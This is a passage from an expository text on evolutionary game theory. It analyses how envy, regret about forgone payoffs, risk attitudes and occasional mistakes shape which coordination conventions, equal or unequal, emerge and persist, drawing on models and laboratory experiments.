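If α is above 1/3 in both villages, meeting at the crossroads is the only convention left. A visitor to either village would rather go elsewhere, while two traders at the crossroads get 0.5 each and have no reason to leave. Under the replicator equation, the population reaches this convention from any starting point where each market has at least some users from both villages. Travelling to the other village dies out because it gives negative utility whenever the traders meet. Then going to the crossroads never does worse than staying at home, and does better whenever the other trader is there. The result is the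 same even if E is 0.1, a tenth of what a visitor earns.

With less envy, all three conventions survive, but the crossroads may still become more likely. Take H = 4, L = 2 and E = 1.9, so that traders earn slightly less at the crossroads than even a visitor earns at a village market. For selfish traders, the Nash product used earlier to test for risk dominance is 4 × 2 = 8 at either village market and 1.9² = 3.61 at the crossroads. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, it falls to 3.5 × 1 = 3.5 at the village markets but stays at 3.61 at the crossroads, which becomes risk-dominant against each of them. Visitors would then prefer everyone to move to the crossroads, but a visitor who moves there alone trades with nobody.

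### Inequitable conventions without envy or regret

Unequal conventions arise easily between groups whose members don't care about inequality. Cochran and O'Connor modelled two groups that are identical except for a label, such as gender, in *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions* (2019). Pairs with one member from each group work on a joint project and then divide what it produces.

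Each person first chooses to shirk, work or toil, which leaves them with 6, 5 or 4 units of benefit from their remaining time. The project succeeds if both work or if at least one of them toils. It then produces 10 units, and each person demands 4, 5 or 6 of them. If the demands add up to more than 10, neither gets any. In the main version of the model, people fix their demand before knowing how much the other will contribute.

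The game has five types of convention. Cochran and O'Connor ran the replicator equation from many random starting points and recorded where the groups ended up. The last column, which is not theirs, gives the value of α above which a Fehr–Schmidt player on the worse side would abandon the convention.

| Convention | Payoffs | Share of starting points | Limit on envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work and demand 5 | 10, 10 | 20.0% | none |
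| One shirks and demands 4, the other toils and demands 6 | 10, 10 | 11.4% | none |
| One shirks, the other toils, both demand 5 | 11, 9 | 33.4% | 1.5 |
| Both work, one demands 6 and the other 4 | 11, 9 | 16.6% | 1.5 + β/2 |
| One shirks and demands 6, the other toils and demands 4 | 12, 8 | 18.6% | 0.5 |

Cochran and O'Connor call a convention equitable if people who contribute more get more and people who contribute the same get the same. Only the conventions in the first two rows are equitable, so more than two thirds of starting points led to an inequitable one. Nothing about the groups explained which one did better.

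This result was fairly robust. Even when the product was worth 400, only 44% of starting points led to equitable conventions. When people could adjust their demands to how much the other person had contributed, and so could in principle reward effort, 56% of starting points still led to inequitable conventions. In a further 9% of cases, some members of one group worked harder than others, and the other group demanded less from those who worked harder.

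They also tried small groups of agents who remember their last few encounters and choose the best reply to them. With ten agents who each remembered ten encounters, 51% of runs ended in an equitable convention. But a single population with no labels to distinguish its members reached the outcome in the first row of the table 60% of the time. Labels let agents divide the labour without discussion, because everyone knows which group is supposed to do the hard work. That same knowledge allows one group to be exploited.

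Envy could prevent these conventions, but the limits in the last column are quite high. In the most unequal convention, the person who toils has utility 8 − 4α, while shirking would end the project and leave both people with 6, so an α above 0.5 is enough to break the convention. The other inequitable conventions last until α reaches at least 1.5. An α above 0.5 also makes it an equilibrium for both groups to shirk and demand 6, because nobody wants to do all the work for the smaller share. Strong envy could thus prevent exploitation either by making the groups share equally or by stopping them from producing anything.

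### Dividing the stag

The stag hunt assumes that hunters share a stag equally, but they don't have to. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) considers hunters who care more about rank than about any amount of meat. In its example, two hunters who both hunt stag get 10 each, and a hare is worth 4. A hunter who takes a hare while the other hunts stag ends up ahead by 4 to 0, so these hunters prefer that outcome to sharing the stag, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This preference for being ahead is the opposite of regret and corresponds to a strongly negative β.

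Tyssedal then supposed that each hunter can veto the hunt after hearing how the stag would be divided. If the two would otherwise catch equal amounts of hare, the weaker hunter refuses anything less than half of the stag. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the weaker hunter's demand depends on α instead. If the stag is worth 20 in total and a hare 4, accepting a share q is worthwhile when

q − α(20 − 2q) ≥ 4, or q ≥ (4 + 20α)/(1 + 2α)

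A selfish hunter would accept 4, a hunter with α = 0.5 would need 7, and one with α = 1 would need 8. As α grows, the demand approaches 10, the share in Tyssedal's model. Envy benefits the weaker hunter here because the stronger one knows about it and can offer more. The two trading villages could not make offers, so envy could only stop them from trading.

The weaker hunter's veto is worth much less when someone else can take their place. In another of Tyssedal's examples, a skilled hunter would get 5 without the hunt, and two possible helpers would get 4 each. The skilled hunter offers one helper 5 and keeps 15, while the other helper still gets 4. A helper who cares only about rank accepts, because accepting puts them ahead of the other helper.

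A helper with Fehr–Schmidt preferences (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) has utility 2.4 from accepting and 3.75 if there is no hunt, so they would prefer no hunt. But if they refuse and the other helper accepts, their utility is 1, so they should accept if they expect to be replaced. Fehr and Schmidt give a similar explanation for unequal outcomes in competitive markets, where one person's refusal can't prevent the inequality.

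Competition for rank can encourage stag hunting. Tyssedal describes a model by Ennio Bilancini and Leonardo Boncinelli in which people play a stag hunt and those with the most meat receive a further reward. Stag hunting prevails when only a few people are rewarded, because a hare is then never enough to earn the reward. When a larger share of people are rewarded, a hare may be enough, and hare hunting prevails.

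### Laboratory experiments

Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano tested unequal coordination games on 124 students at Osaka University, in *Voluntary redistribution mechanism in asymmetric coordination games*. Half of the students had the role of player 1 and half had the role of player 2 throughout, with a new anonymous partner each round. Both players chose X or Y. If both chose Y, they earned 100 points each. If both chose X, they earned more in total but player 1 got two, four or six times as much as player 2. In the versions where the ratio is four, the payoffs (player 1 first) are

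| Game | Both X | 1 plays X, 2 plays Y | 1 plays Y, 2 plays X | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | 440, 110 | 60, 50 | 380, 60 | 100, 100 |
| Conflicting-interest | 320, 80 | 60, 20 | 260, 60 | 100, 100 |

In the common-interest games, as in the crossroads example, Y pays both players equally, but both earn more from X. In the conflicting-interest games, player 2 earns 20 points less from coordinating on X than on Y. X is equally risk-dominant in all six games, so risk dominance can't explain differences between them.

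Half of the students first chose an outcome for both players by themselves. Every student then played the six games twice, first without transfers and then with the option to give points to the other player after seeing the result.

| | Common-interest | Conflicting-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Both X, without transfers | 81% | 48% |
| Both X, with transfers | 90% | 70% |
| Mismatch, without transfers | 18% | 45% |
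| Mismatch, with transfers | 10% | 27% |

When players had the option to give, their total earnings rose by 4.7% in the common-interest games and by 12.8% in the conflicting-interest games. Only the player 2s gained significantly, because the player 1s gave away roughly what they had gained from better coordination. But everyone played without transfers first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

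Inequity aversion explains some of these results. In the common-interest games, students chose Y more often as the gap grew, which selfish players would have no reason to do. Most of the increase came from a small group who switched to Y at higher ratios. Player 1s also gave more when the gap was larger.

However, most of the player 2s showed very little envy. When they could choose the outcome themselves in the common-interest games, they chose for both to play X in 83 of 90 cases. With a ratio of six, this gave them 110 points and player 1 660, instead of 100 each. A Fehr–Schmidt player would accept being 550 points behind in return for 10 extra points only if α were below 10/550, or about 0.02. Thirty students made this choice, and only seven choices across all three games went against X, so at least 23 of the 30 must have had an α this low. Such low values are hard to reconcile with those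 that Fehr and Schmidt infer from bargaining experiments.

Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano attribute most of the effect of transfers to reciprocity. They argue that a player 2 who chooses X in a conflicting-interest game gives up some of their own payoff for player 1's benefit, and that player 1 rewards the sacrifice. Player 1s gave something in 44% of conflicting-interest games but only 31% of common-interest games, even though the payoff gap when both play X is smaller in the conflicting-interest games. Pure inequity aversion would predict larger gifts where the gap is larger.

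This is good evidence against inequity aversion as the only motive, but weaker evidence for rewarding sacrifice in particular, because player 2 is also poorer in the conflicting-interest games, with 80 points instead of 110. In the paper's reciprocity model, player 1's gift equals a weight minus player 2's payoff, so player 1 would give more in these games even if the weight were the same in both kinds of game. The model also predicts that gifts don't depend on the size of the gap, but the actual gifts did.

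People's beliefs about whether others dislike inequality may matter as much as their own dislike of it. Chmura, Kube and colleagues, in *Testing (Beliefs about) Social Preferences*, gave players a choice between an equal convention and an unequal one that paid both of them more. Players coordinated on the unequal convention less often when the gap between their payoffs was larger, as inequity aversion predicts. But beliefs about the opponent explained the results better than a preference for equality did. A player who doesn't mind inequality may still choose the equal convention if they think the other player minds. A population could therefore avoid an unequal convention even if hardly any of its members dislike inequality.

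Inequality doesn't always make coordination harder, though. In *Social Preferences and Coordination*, Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020) raised the payoffs from coordinating for some players but not others. Coordination increased, even among the players whose own payoffs stayed the same, although inequity aversion could be expected to reduce it. These players seem to have cared more about increasing what others earned than about falling behind them.

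Some behaviour that looks like a social preference may also be the result of mistakes. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, studied a game where everyone benefits if at least one person volunteers, but volunteering costs some people more than others. In each equilibrium without randomisation, exactly one person volunteers and bears the whole cost. They compared several models, including the Fehr–Schmidt model, on their own data and on data from an earlier experiment. A model in which people have no concern for others and choose better actions more often, but not always, fit both datasets best, though it didn't explain all of the data.

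## Does regret about forgone payoffs favour the safe convention?

In the stag hunt, regret about forgone payoffs, the gap between what a player got and what they could have got, usually either makes no difference or favours the risk-dominant convention, which is stag for the selfish hunters in the running example and hare for the envious ones. But it can favour the safe convention, hare, if people who hunt hare never find out what they missed. The figures below are new calculations unless a source is named.

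### Minimax regret and risk dominance

A hunter who has no idea how likely the partner is to hunt stag will hunt hare under maximin. Under minimax regret, which Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020) trace to Savage in 1951, the hunter instead chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret about forgone payoffs.

A stag hunter's largest regret is P − S, which occurs when the partner hunts hare, since hare would have given P instead of S. A hare hunter's largest regret is R − T, when the partner hunts stag and stag would have given R instead of T. Minimax regret therefore picks stag when P − S is smaller than R − T, which is also when stag is risk-dominant. With envy and regret included, the two quantities become L and G from the threshold formula.

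| | Selfish hunters | α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest forgone-payoff regret from stag | 1 | 4 |
| Largest forgone-payoff regret from hare | 2 | 2.75 |
| Choice under minimax regret | stag | hare |
| Worst utility from stag | 0 | −3 |
| Worst utility from hare | 1 | 1 |
| Choice under maximin | hare | hare |

Maximin picks hare for any non-negative α and any β below 1, so envy doesn't affect its choice. Under minimax regret, envy can change the choice, and the switch happens at the same point as under risk dominance.

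The link is even closer if hunters can randomise. Someone who hunts stag with probability q has an expected forgone-payoff regret of (1 − q)G if the partner hunts stag and qL if the partner hunts hare. The larger of these two regrets is minimised when they are equal, at q = G/(L + G). This value of q equals the size of the stag basin in the one-population replicator model, which is 67% for the selfish hunters and 41% for the envious ones.

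### Regret in players who have beliefs

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, assume that a player has beliefs about what others will do and maximises expected utility. Utility is the material payoff minus θ times a function of the forgone-payoff gap, where θ measures how much the player minds the gap. In the linear case, the function is the gap itself.

Linear forgone-payoff regret doesn't change the threshold x* = L/(L + G) in the stag hunt. It adds θL to the loss from hunting stag alone and θG to the loss from hunting hare when the partner hunts stag, so both losses grow by a factor of 1 + θ and their ratio stays the same. Battigalli and colleagues prove a similar result for a single person choosing under uncertainty, provided the person always learns afterwards what the other option would have paid.

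The threshold does move if large gaps hurt disproportionately. Suppose the pain is the square of the gap and θ = 1. For selfish hunters, the two losses become 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 4 = 6, so x* falls from 0.33 to 0.25. For envious hunters, x* rises from 0.59 to 0.66, and in both cases the larger basin grows.

Hunters in the running example can always work out what the other choice would have paid, because a hare is worth 3 if the partner hunted stag and 1 if not. Now suppose a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does, while R is still 5 and S is still 0. A hare hunter who doesn't learn what the partner did can't tell whether a stag hunt would have succeeded. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, this hunter compares the hare with the average payoff from hunting stag. If 45% of the population hunts stag, that average is 2.25 and the hare hunter's forgone-payoff regret is 0.25. A hare hunter who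 always found out would have a regret of 3 in 45% of hunts, or 1.35 on average.

Hunting hare is therefore more attractive when hare hunters don't find out what they missed. In this game, selfish hunters without forgone-payoff regret have a threshold of 0.40. With linear forgone-payoff regret and θ = 1, the threshold is still 0.40 if hare hunters find out what they missed, but 0.50 if they don't. If they don't find out and θ = 2, it is 0.53, so hare becomes risk-dominant.

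### The game of regret

People often find out how an option they turned down would have worked out by seeing what happens to someone who took it. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) models this situation with several regret-averse people, building on a proof that a regret-averse person is never better off with more information after choosing. In the model, each person's choice can affect what the others find out, but not how much money they get.

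Take two friends who each choose between a certain payoff of 1 and a bet that pays 2 with probability 0.55 and nothing otherwise. If both bet, they bet on the same event. Anyone who bets learns the result, while a friend who takes the certain payoff learns it only if the other bets. With linear forgone-payoff regret and θ = 1, Battigalli and colleagues' utility function gives

| Expected utility of the row player | The other takes the certain payoff | The other bets |
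|---|---|---|
| Takes the certain payoff | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Bets | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Someone who bets gets 1.1 on average but regrets forgoing 1 in the 45% of cases where the bet loses, so their average payoff minus regret is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. Someone who takes the certain payoff and doesn't learn the bet's outcome knows only that the bet was worth 0.1 more on average. If the other friend bets, they learn 55% of the time that they missed out on a whole unit.

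The two private decisions have become a coordination game with two stable equilibria, one where both friends bet and one where neither does. Both are better off when neither bets. This holds whenever the game has these two equilibria, because betting gives the same utility whatever the other friend does, and neither friend would keep the certain payoff unless it gave more utility than betting.

The game is a stag hunt in which taking the certain payoff corresponds to hunting stag. It is the better option only if the other friend takes it too, whereas the value of betting doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Betting is therefore the safe convention as defined here, even though it is financially riskier.

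The better equilibrium, in which both friends take the certain payoff, is not always risk-dominant. It is at θ = 1, because against a friend who chooses each option half the time, taking the certain payoff yields 0.675 on average and betting yields 0.65. If θ is between about 0.29 and 0.8, both equilibria exist but betting is risk-dominant. Below about 0.29, both friends bet.

Larger groups make the better convention harder to reach, because one person who bets can reveal the result to everyone. With θ = 1 and random pairs, people are better off taking the certain payoff if at least 44% of the population does so. In random groups of five whose members see each other's results, this threshold rises to 82%.

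### Learning from forgone payoffs

Players can also use forgone payoffs to learn, without anticipating how they will feel. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed such a rule in 2000, and *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) describes and tests it. After each round, a player adds up how much more another action would have earned in all the rounds where they took their current action, with the other player's moves unchanged. They divide this sum by the total number of rounds so far. If the result is positive, they switch to the other action with a probability proportional to its size, and otherwise they keep their current action.

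In the earlier example, where a player hunts hare for ten rounds and the partner hunts stag in six of them, the result is 0.8. If the switching probability is an eighth of this, the player hunts stag in the next round with probability 0.1. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.25 who applies the same rule to utilities gets only 0.05 and switches with a probability of about 0.006. A hare hunter may switch only if the partner has hunted stag in more than a share x* of the rounds in which the player hunted hare. Envy therefore makes it harder for these learners, too, to leave the safe convention.

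Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the players' combinations of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which nobody could gain by consistently replacing one of their actions with another. Players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, but in a correlated equilibrium their actions may be linked, as when drivers obey a traffic light. The result does not require an outside signal like the traffic light, because the players' shared history can link their actions.

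We can't tell from the theorem which convention a population will reach. In the stag hunt, the correlated equilibria include all-stag, all-hare, and a pattern in which everyone hunts stag on some days and hare on others. Friedman and colleagues also found that convergence can be extremely slow. In one simulated run of 20,000 rounds of a three-action game, one player kept the same action until about round 4,500, and the other then kept theirs until about round 10,000.

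### Do people reach efficient and fair equilibria this way?

Friedman and colleagues recruited 274 people from Monash University's subject pool and had them play one of two games, in pairs fixed for 50 rounds at a time. In Chicken, each player either yields or doesn't. Both get 500 if both yield and 100 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 200 and the other 600.

Chicken has two Nash equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one player always yields and the other never does. It also has a correlated equilibrium in which both yield a third of the time and each player yields alone a third of the time. Each player then earns 433 on average, which is fairer than either of those Nash equilibria and gives the pair more in total. A player who is meant to yield gains nothing by refusing, since the other is equally likely to yield or not and either action earns 350 on average.

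Some participants saw what the other action would have earned in the rounds in which they took their current action. Others saw only what each action had earned them on average. Participants with low information saw little else, while those with high information also saw their own payoff table and the other player's actions and payoffs. The shares below are for the last 30 rounds of each match.

| Outcome in Chicken | Forgone payoffs, low information | Past averages, low information | Forgone payoffs, high information | Past averages, high information |
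|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player yields | 85% | 49% | 26% | 34% |
| Both yield | 7% | 39% | 58% | 44% |
| Neither yields | 7% | 12% | 17% | 23% |

Forgone payoffs alone led mostly to the unequal Nash equilibria. Past averages came closest to the fair correlated equilibrium, although Hart and Mas-Colell's original theorem doesn't cover them. With high information, the most common outcome was that both players yielded, which is even better for the pair but isn't an equilibrium of a single round.

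The other game, devised by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, has three actions. Players who pick the same action get nothing, and otherwise one gets 200 and the other 100. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, so they pick the same action a third of the time and average 100 each. In the efficient and fair correlated equilibrium, they never pick the same action and average 150 each. Participants picked the same action in 15% to 22% of rounds, so they did better than the Nash equilibrium but didn't reach the correlated one.

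In an earlier version of the paper, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) also looked at each pair's average payoffs. With forgone payoffs and low information, 43% of pairs in the three-action game had payoffs that some correlated equilibrium could produce, although such payoffs make up only 11% of the feasible range. The figures for Chicken were 57% and 27%, but many of those pairs had settled on an unequal Nash equilibrium. Participants were generally more likely to switch when the other action would have earned them much more, as they would under the learning rule. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people respond to forgone payoffs, but not that doing so makes them share equally.

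### Can it pay to care about forgone payoffs?

In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2017) asked whether people who judge their options by forgone payoffs could do better than people who judge them by actual payoffs. They modelled evolutionary competition between ways of choosing across many games, where success depends on actual payoffs. In one case study, choosing by forgone payoffs gave an evolutionary advantage, even though it misrepresents what counts for success.

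The advantage depends on imprecise beliefs. If both types think the partner will hunt stag with probability x, both compare xG with (1 − x)L and make the same choice. If neither can assign a probability to the partner's choice and both prepare for the worst, the faithful type follows maximin and the other type follows minimax regret. In any symmetric two-action game where these rules disagree, minimax regret earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action.

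The range of games also matters. If the stag hunt in the running example were the only game, a few selfish followers of minimax regret would do badly in a population that follows maximin. They would hunt stag and get 0, while the hare hunters around them would get 1.

### How does it differ from envy?

In the stag hunt, forgone-payoff regret and the fairness motives both arise only when the two hunters choose differently. But the fairness motives depend on the gap between the two hunters' payoffs, T − S, while regret depends on the gap between a hunter's own possible payoffs.

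The difference matters more when a convention pays people unequally. In an equilibrium without randomness, no player could have got more by acting differently, so nobody regrets a forgone payoff, however little they earn. In Chicken, the player who always yields gets 200 while the other gets 600, but would have got only 100 by refusing. A Fehr–Schmidt player with α above 0.25 would still refuse.

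This may help explain why unequal outcomes were much rarer when participants in the Chicken experiment could see each other's payoffs. But the same information made it easier to see that both could gain by yielding, so the result isn't clear evidence of envy.

Envy can also make people conform, as forgone-payoff regret does, but reverse which convention is better. If the two friends choosing whether to bet had α = 1 and β = 0.25 but no forgone-payoff regret, each would still want to do whatever the other did. Neither would be ahead or behind if they made the same choice, so each would have an average utility of 1.1 if both bet and 1 if both took the certain payoff. They would be better off if both bet, whereas the friends with forgone-payoff regret were better off if neither did.

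## Which convention lasts when people make occasional mistakes?

Under the replicator equation, a population that has settled on a convention never leaves it. But people sometimes do something different, by mistake or to see what happens, and if enough do so at about the same time, the population can switch to the other convention. In the stag hunt, the convention that best survives such mistakes changes from stag to hare when envy is strong enough. The mistake counts and waiting times below are new calculations, except where a source is named.

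### Counting mistakes

Suppose 100 people hunt in random pairs. From time to time, one person, picked at random, reconsiders what to hunt. They usually choose whatever does better against the current population, but with a small probability ε they choose the other action. The population never settles permanently, because a long enough run of mistakes can always happen. A convention is stochastically stable if the population spends almost all its time there as ε approaches zero. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) credits the idea to Foster and Young (1990), Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), and Young (1993).

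Finding the stochastically stable convention mostly requires counting the mistakes needed to leave each convention. Selfish hunters in the running example have a threshold of one third. If everyone hunts hare, 34 people must hunt stag by mistake before stag becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts stag, 67 must hunt hare by mistake before hare becomes the better choice. The probability of a run of 34 mistakes is roughly proportional to ε³⁴, and that of a run of 67 is roughly proportional to ε⁶⁷, which is far smaller.

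| | Selfish hunters | α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold x* | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistakes needed to leave all-hare | 34 | 60 |
| Mistakes needed to leave all-stag | 67 | 41 |
| Stochastically stable convention | all-stag | all-hare |

Because of the difference between the counts, the selfish population spends about 3 × 10³¹ times as long near all-stag as near all-hare, even when ε is as high as 0.1.

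In a large population, the comparison depends only on whether x* is above or below one half, so the stochastically stable convention is the risk-dominant one. Young reports that Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed this for symmetric two-action games and that he showed it for asymmetric ones. The earlier condition on α − β therefore also determines which convention lasts. In the running example, all-hare lasts when envy exceeds regret by more than 1/3.

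If players get nothing when they fail to match, and both get the same payoff when they follow the same convention, the convention with the highest payoff is stochastically stable, so mistakes don't always favour caution. Hare hunting can outlast stag hunting only because a hare hunter still gets something when the partner hunts stag.

### Is the wait too long?

In a large, well-mixed population, the starting point is a much better guide to what people will do than stochastic stability is, because these transitions take too long to matter. Suppose a tenth of choices are mistakes and each person reconsiders once a day on average. A population of 100 selfish hunters who all hunt hare would take about two million years to reach the threshold. If the population instead consisted of 100 inequity-averse hunters with α = 1 and β = 0.25 who all hunted stag, it would take about 220 billion years to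 leave that convention.

Small groups switch conventions much faster. Ten selfish hunters leave all-hare after about a month, since this takes only four mistakes. Ten envious hunters leave all-stag after about six months and all-hare after about four years. But small groups also favor one convention less strongly. Ten envious hunters spend about 90% of their time closer to all-hare, whereas 100 would spend almost all of their time there.

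Large populations can also change quickly if people interact only with their neighbours, as in some of the models that Young contrasts with his own. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring and each chooses one action to use with both neighbours. A selfish hare hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour does better by switching to stag, because half of their partners hunt stag and the threshold is one third. If one person hunts stag by mistake and a neighbour reconsiders before that person switches back, both then do better by continuing to hunt stag, and stag hunting can spread around a ring of any size. Going from all-stag to all-hare takes mistakes by at least half the ring.

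With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the threshold is above one half and the direction reverses, so one person who hunts hare by mistake can start the collapse of stag hunting. The waiting times for a well-mixed population may therefore understate how much envy matters when people interact locally.

Young considers two further changes to the model. In one, people know only a random sample of what others did last time, so the number of mistakes needed depends on the size of the sample instead of the population. This means far fewer mistakes are needed, but in a large population many people would have to hear about the same few mistakes, which is itself unlikely.

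In the other, a speech or a news story changes many people's behaviour at once. If each such event made ten people switch, four would be enough to move 100 selfish hunters from all-hare to the stag basin, and moving them back would take seven. Young argues that the same convention remains stable as long as each event affects only a small part of the population.

### Risk aversion and risk seeking

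So far the hunters have averaged their utilities over possible partners. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, instead suppose that players judge an uncertain payoff X by its entropic risk measure,

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)]

where E is the average over possible partners. When θ is close to zero, this is roughly the average payoff plus θ/2 times the variance. Players with a negative θ are risk-averse and players with a positive θ are risk-seeking. This θ is unrelated to the weight on forgone payoffs in the previous section.

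In the running example, hunting stag with a partner who chooses each action half the time is worth 2.5 to a risk-neutral hunter but only 1.9 to one with θ = −0.2. In the notation of the stag hunt, the threshold becomes

x* = [exp(θP) − exp(θS)] / [exp(θP) − exp(θS) + exp(θR) − exp(θT)]

The players reconsider one at a time, under one of two rules. Under best response with mutations, they choose the worse action with the same small probability however much worse it is. Under the logit rule, the worse the action is, the less likely they are to choose it.

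Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the two rules have the same general effect. If one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin, the maximin equilibrium is stochastically stable when θ is below a single threshold, and the payoff-dominant one is when θ is above it. This holds for large enough populations, and the size required may grow without limit as θ approaches the threshold.

One of the paper's examples has R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 3. Risk-neutral players have a threshold of 0.6, so the maximin equilibrium is stochastically stable. The paper doesn't give the switching points for this game, but its formulas imply a θ of about 0.28 with mutations and about 0.42 under the logit rule. Moderately risk-seeking players can therefore sustain the more rewarding convention.

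Inequity aversion can't do the same in this game, because regret would have to exceed envy by more than 0.5, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. For inequity-averse players who are neutral towards risk, the two revision rules always agree, because the difference between the two actions' utilities changes linearly with the share of players choosing each action. For risk-sensitive players the change isn't linear, so the two switching points differ.

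Mohammadi and colleagues also simulated two populations of 100 agents that preferred different conventions. As one population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the convention that gave it a higher payoff. But each run had only 1,500 revisions, and the probability of a mistake at each revision was exp(−10), so only about one run in 15 would have contained any mistakes. The simulations are therefore evidence about which convention the populations reach from a half-and-half start, while the evidence about which one lasts comes from the proofs.

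For games with more than two actions, the paper gives values of θ that are sufficient to select a convention but may be more extreme than necessary. Applied to the running example, this result guarantees all-hare when θ is below −0.69, but the exact formula for two actions shows that −0.20 is enough.

The entropic measure is only one way to represent attitudes to risk. In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) give a condition that covers every increase in risk aversion within expected utility theory. They call an action safer than another if greater risk aversion always expands the set of beliefs at which a person prefers it. When there are two possible situations and each action is the right choice in one of them, the safer action's payoff when right must be no higher than the other action's payoff when right, and its payoff when wrong must be no lower than the other's when wrong.

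Hare meets both requirements in the stag hunt. A hare hunter gets 1 when hare is the right choice, while a stag hunter gets 5 when stag is. When the choice is wrong, a hare hunter gets 3 and a stag hunter gets nothing. So if hare is risk-dominant, it stays risk-dominant as people become more risk-averse.

Stag has no such protection. In an example from Pease and Whitmeyer, one action gives 16 if the other player matches it and 0 otherwise, while the other action gives 8 if matched and 7 otherwise. Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, the first has the higher average payoff, 8 versus 7.5. If the players' utility is the square root of their payoff, the second has the higher average utility, about 2.74 versus 2.

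### How does envy differ from risk aversion?

In the stag hunt game, envy and risk aversion both make a failed attempt to catch a stag count for more, and either can change the lasting convention from hunting stag to hunting hare.

However, risk aversion depends only on a person's own payoffs, while envy can destroy a convention even when there is no uncertainty. In the trading villages, a risk-averse trader who was sure of meeting someone would still travel, because a visitor earns more than nothing, but a sufficiently envious trader would stay at home.

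The two can also work in opposite directions. Pease and Whitmeyer describe a group in which everyone benefits if at least one person reports wrongdoing, but anyone who reports loses part of that benefit. Risk aversion favours reporting, because its payoff is certain, while the payoff from staying silent depends on whether someone else reports. Envy discourages reporting, because a person who reports alone ends up worse off than everyone who stayed silent, but regret encourages it, because someone who stays silent while others report ends up better off than they do.

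Some conventions are stable whatever people's attitude to risk. An equilibrium is super-dominant if it is both payoff-dominant and maximin, though it may tie on one of the two. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, two players get 4 each if both choose the first action and 2 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 1 and the other gets nothing. The convention of choosing the first action is stochastically stable for every θ, under both revision rules, if the population is large enough. The result also holds for two populations with different attitudes to risk.

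A super-dominant equilibrium is secure against both envy and regret. When two players choose different actions, the one following the super-dominant convention is never behind, so envy can only make the other action less attractive. Regret can make the super-dominant action less attractive, but it could reverse risk dominance only if β were at least 1. The stag hunt has no super-dominant equilibrium because all-stag is payoff-dominant while hare is the maximin action.

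### Loss aversion and zero-sum norms

The evidence on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than gains of the same size, is less clear. *Cognitive Biases and the Evolutionary Origins of Zero-Sum Norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) models a population in which the game people believe they are playing also evolves. The game that becomes most common is the norm, and under a zero-sum norm people treat one person's gain as another's loss.

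In the researchers' calculations, risk-neutral populations moved towards coordination games. Risk-averse populations moved towards the prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, a game in which defecting is best for each player and mutual defection is also efficient. Adding loss aversion moved the population back towards coordination games, so the researchers predict that greater loss aversion should weaken zero-sum beliefs.

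In the paper's abstract, Mengesha and colleagues claim the reverse, that strong loss aversion locks populations into zero-sum norms. The strength of the aversion might explain part of the conflict, since some effects in the model reverse as the aversions grow. But the main comparison between populations supports the prediction more than it supports the claim in the abstract. They leave testing the model against real data to later work, so it's probably too early to say which way loss aversion pushes a population.

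### Equal contracts without a fairness motive

Mistakes can favour equal conventions even among people who don't care about equality. Young gives the example of a couple who must agree on who owns the property in their marriage. If they propose different arrangements, both get nothing.

| Convention | Payoff to women | Payoff to men |
|---|---|---|
| Women own the property | 5 | 1 |
| Joint ownership | 3 | 3 |
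| Men own the property | 1 | 5 |

When the convention is that women own everything, men get 1 but could get 3 from joint ownership, so they do better by proposing it once a quarter of women propose it by mistake. Under joint ownership, women could get 5 by owning everything, but demanding this benefits them only if at least three eighths of men concede it. The equal convention is harder to leave because neither side is dissatisfied enough to respond to a few mistakes.

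With three conventions, a full comparison adds up the mistakes needed to reach each convention from the other two. Moving from one kind of sole ownership to the other takes mistakes by at least a sixth of one side. The total is therefore 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42, for joint ownership and 1/6 + 3/8, or about 0.54, for either kind of sole ownership. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because it has the lowest total.

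People in this model maximise their own payoffs without comparing them with anyone else's. Even so, joint ownership would remain stable if it gave each partner as little as 2.24 (the square root of 5), for a couple's total of about 4.5 instead of 6. If people deviate deliberately, and only towards arrangements that suit their own side, more deviations are needed, but the minimum payoff is still 2.24.

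Young proves more generally that, in games where mismatched players get nothing, the stable convention is efficient and comes close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, where a group's satisfaction is its payoff as a share of the most it could get under any convention. In one of his examples with more than two conventions, a convention that gives 6 to each side is stochastically stable, even though one that gives 4 to one side and 10 to the other is risk-dominant. *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) similarly finds that best replies with occasional errors tend to lead to efficient contracts that give neither side an extreme share.

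Envy and regret can strengthen this tendency. When hosts in the trading villages earn 4 and visitors earn 2, Young's method selects the crossroads among selfish traders if the crossroads pays each trader more than about 2.83. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that threshold falls to about 1.87. Equal conventions can last among selfish people too, but inequity aversion lets them last at a larger loss of total payoff.

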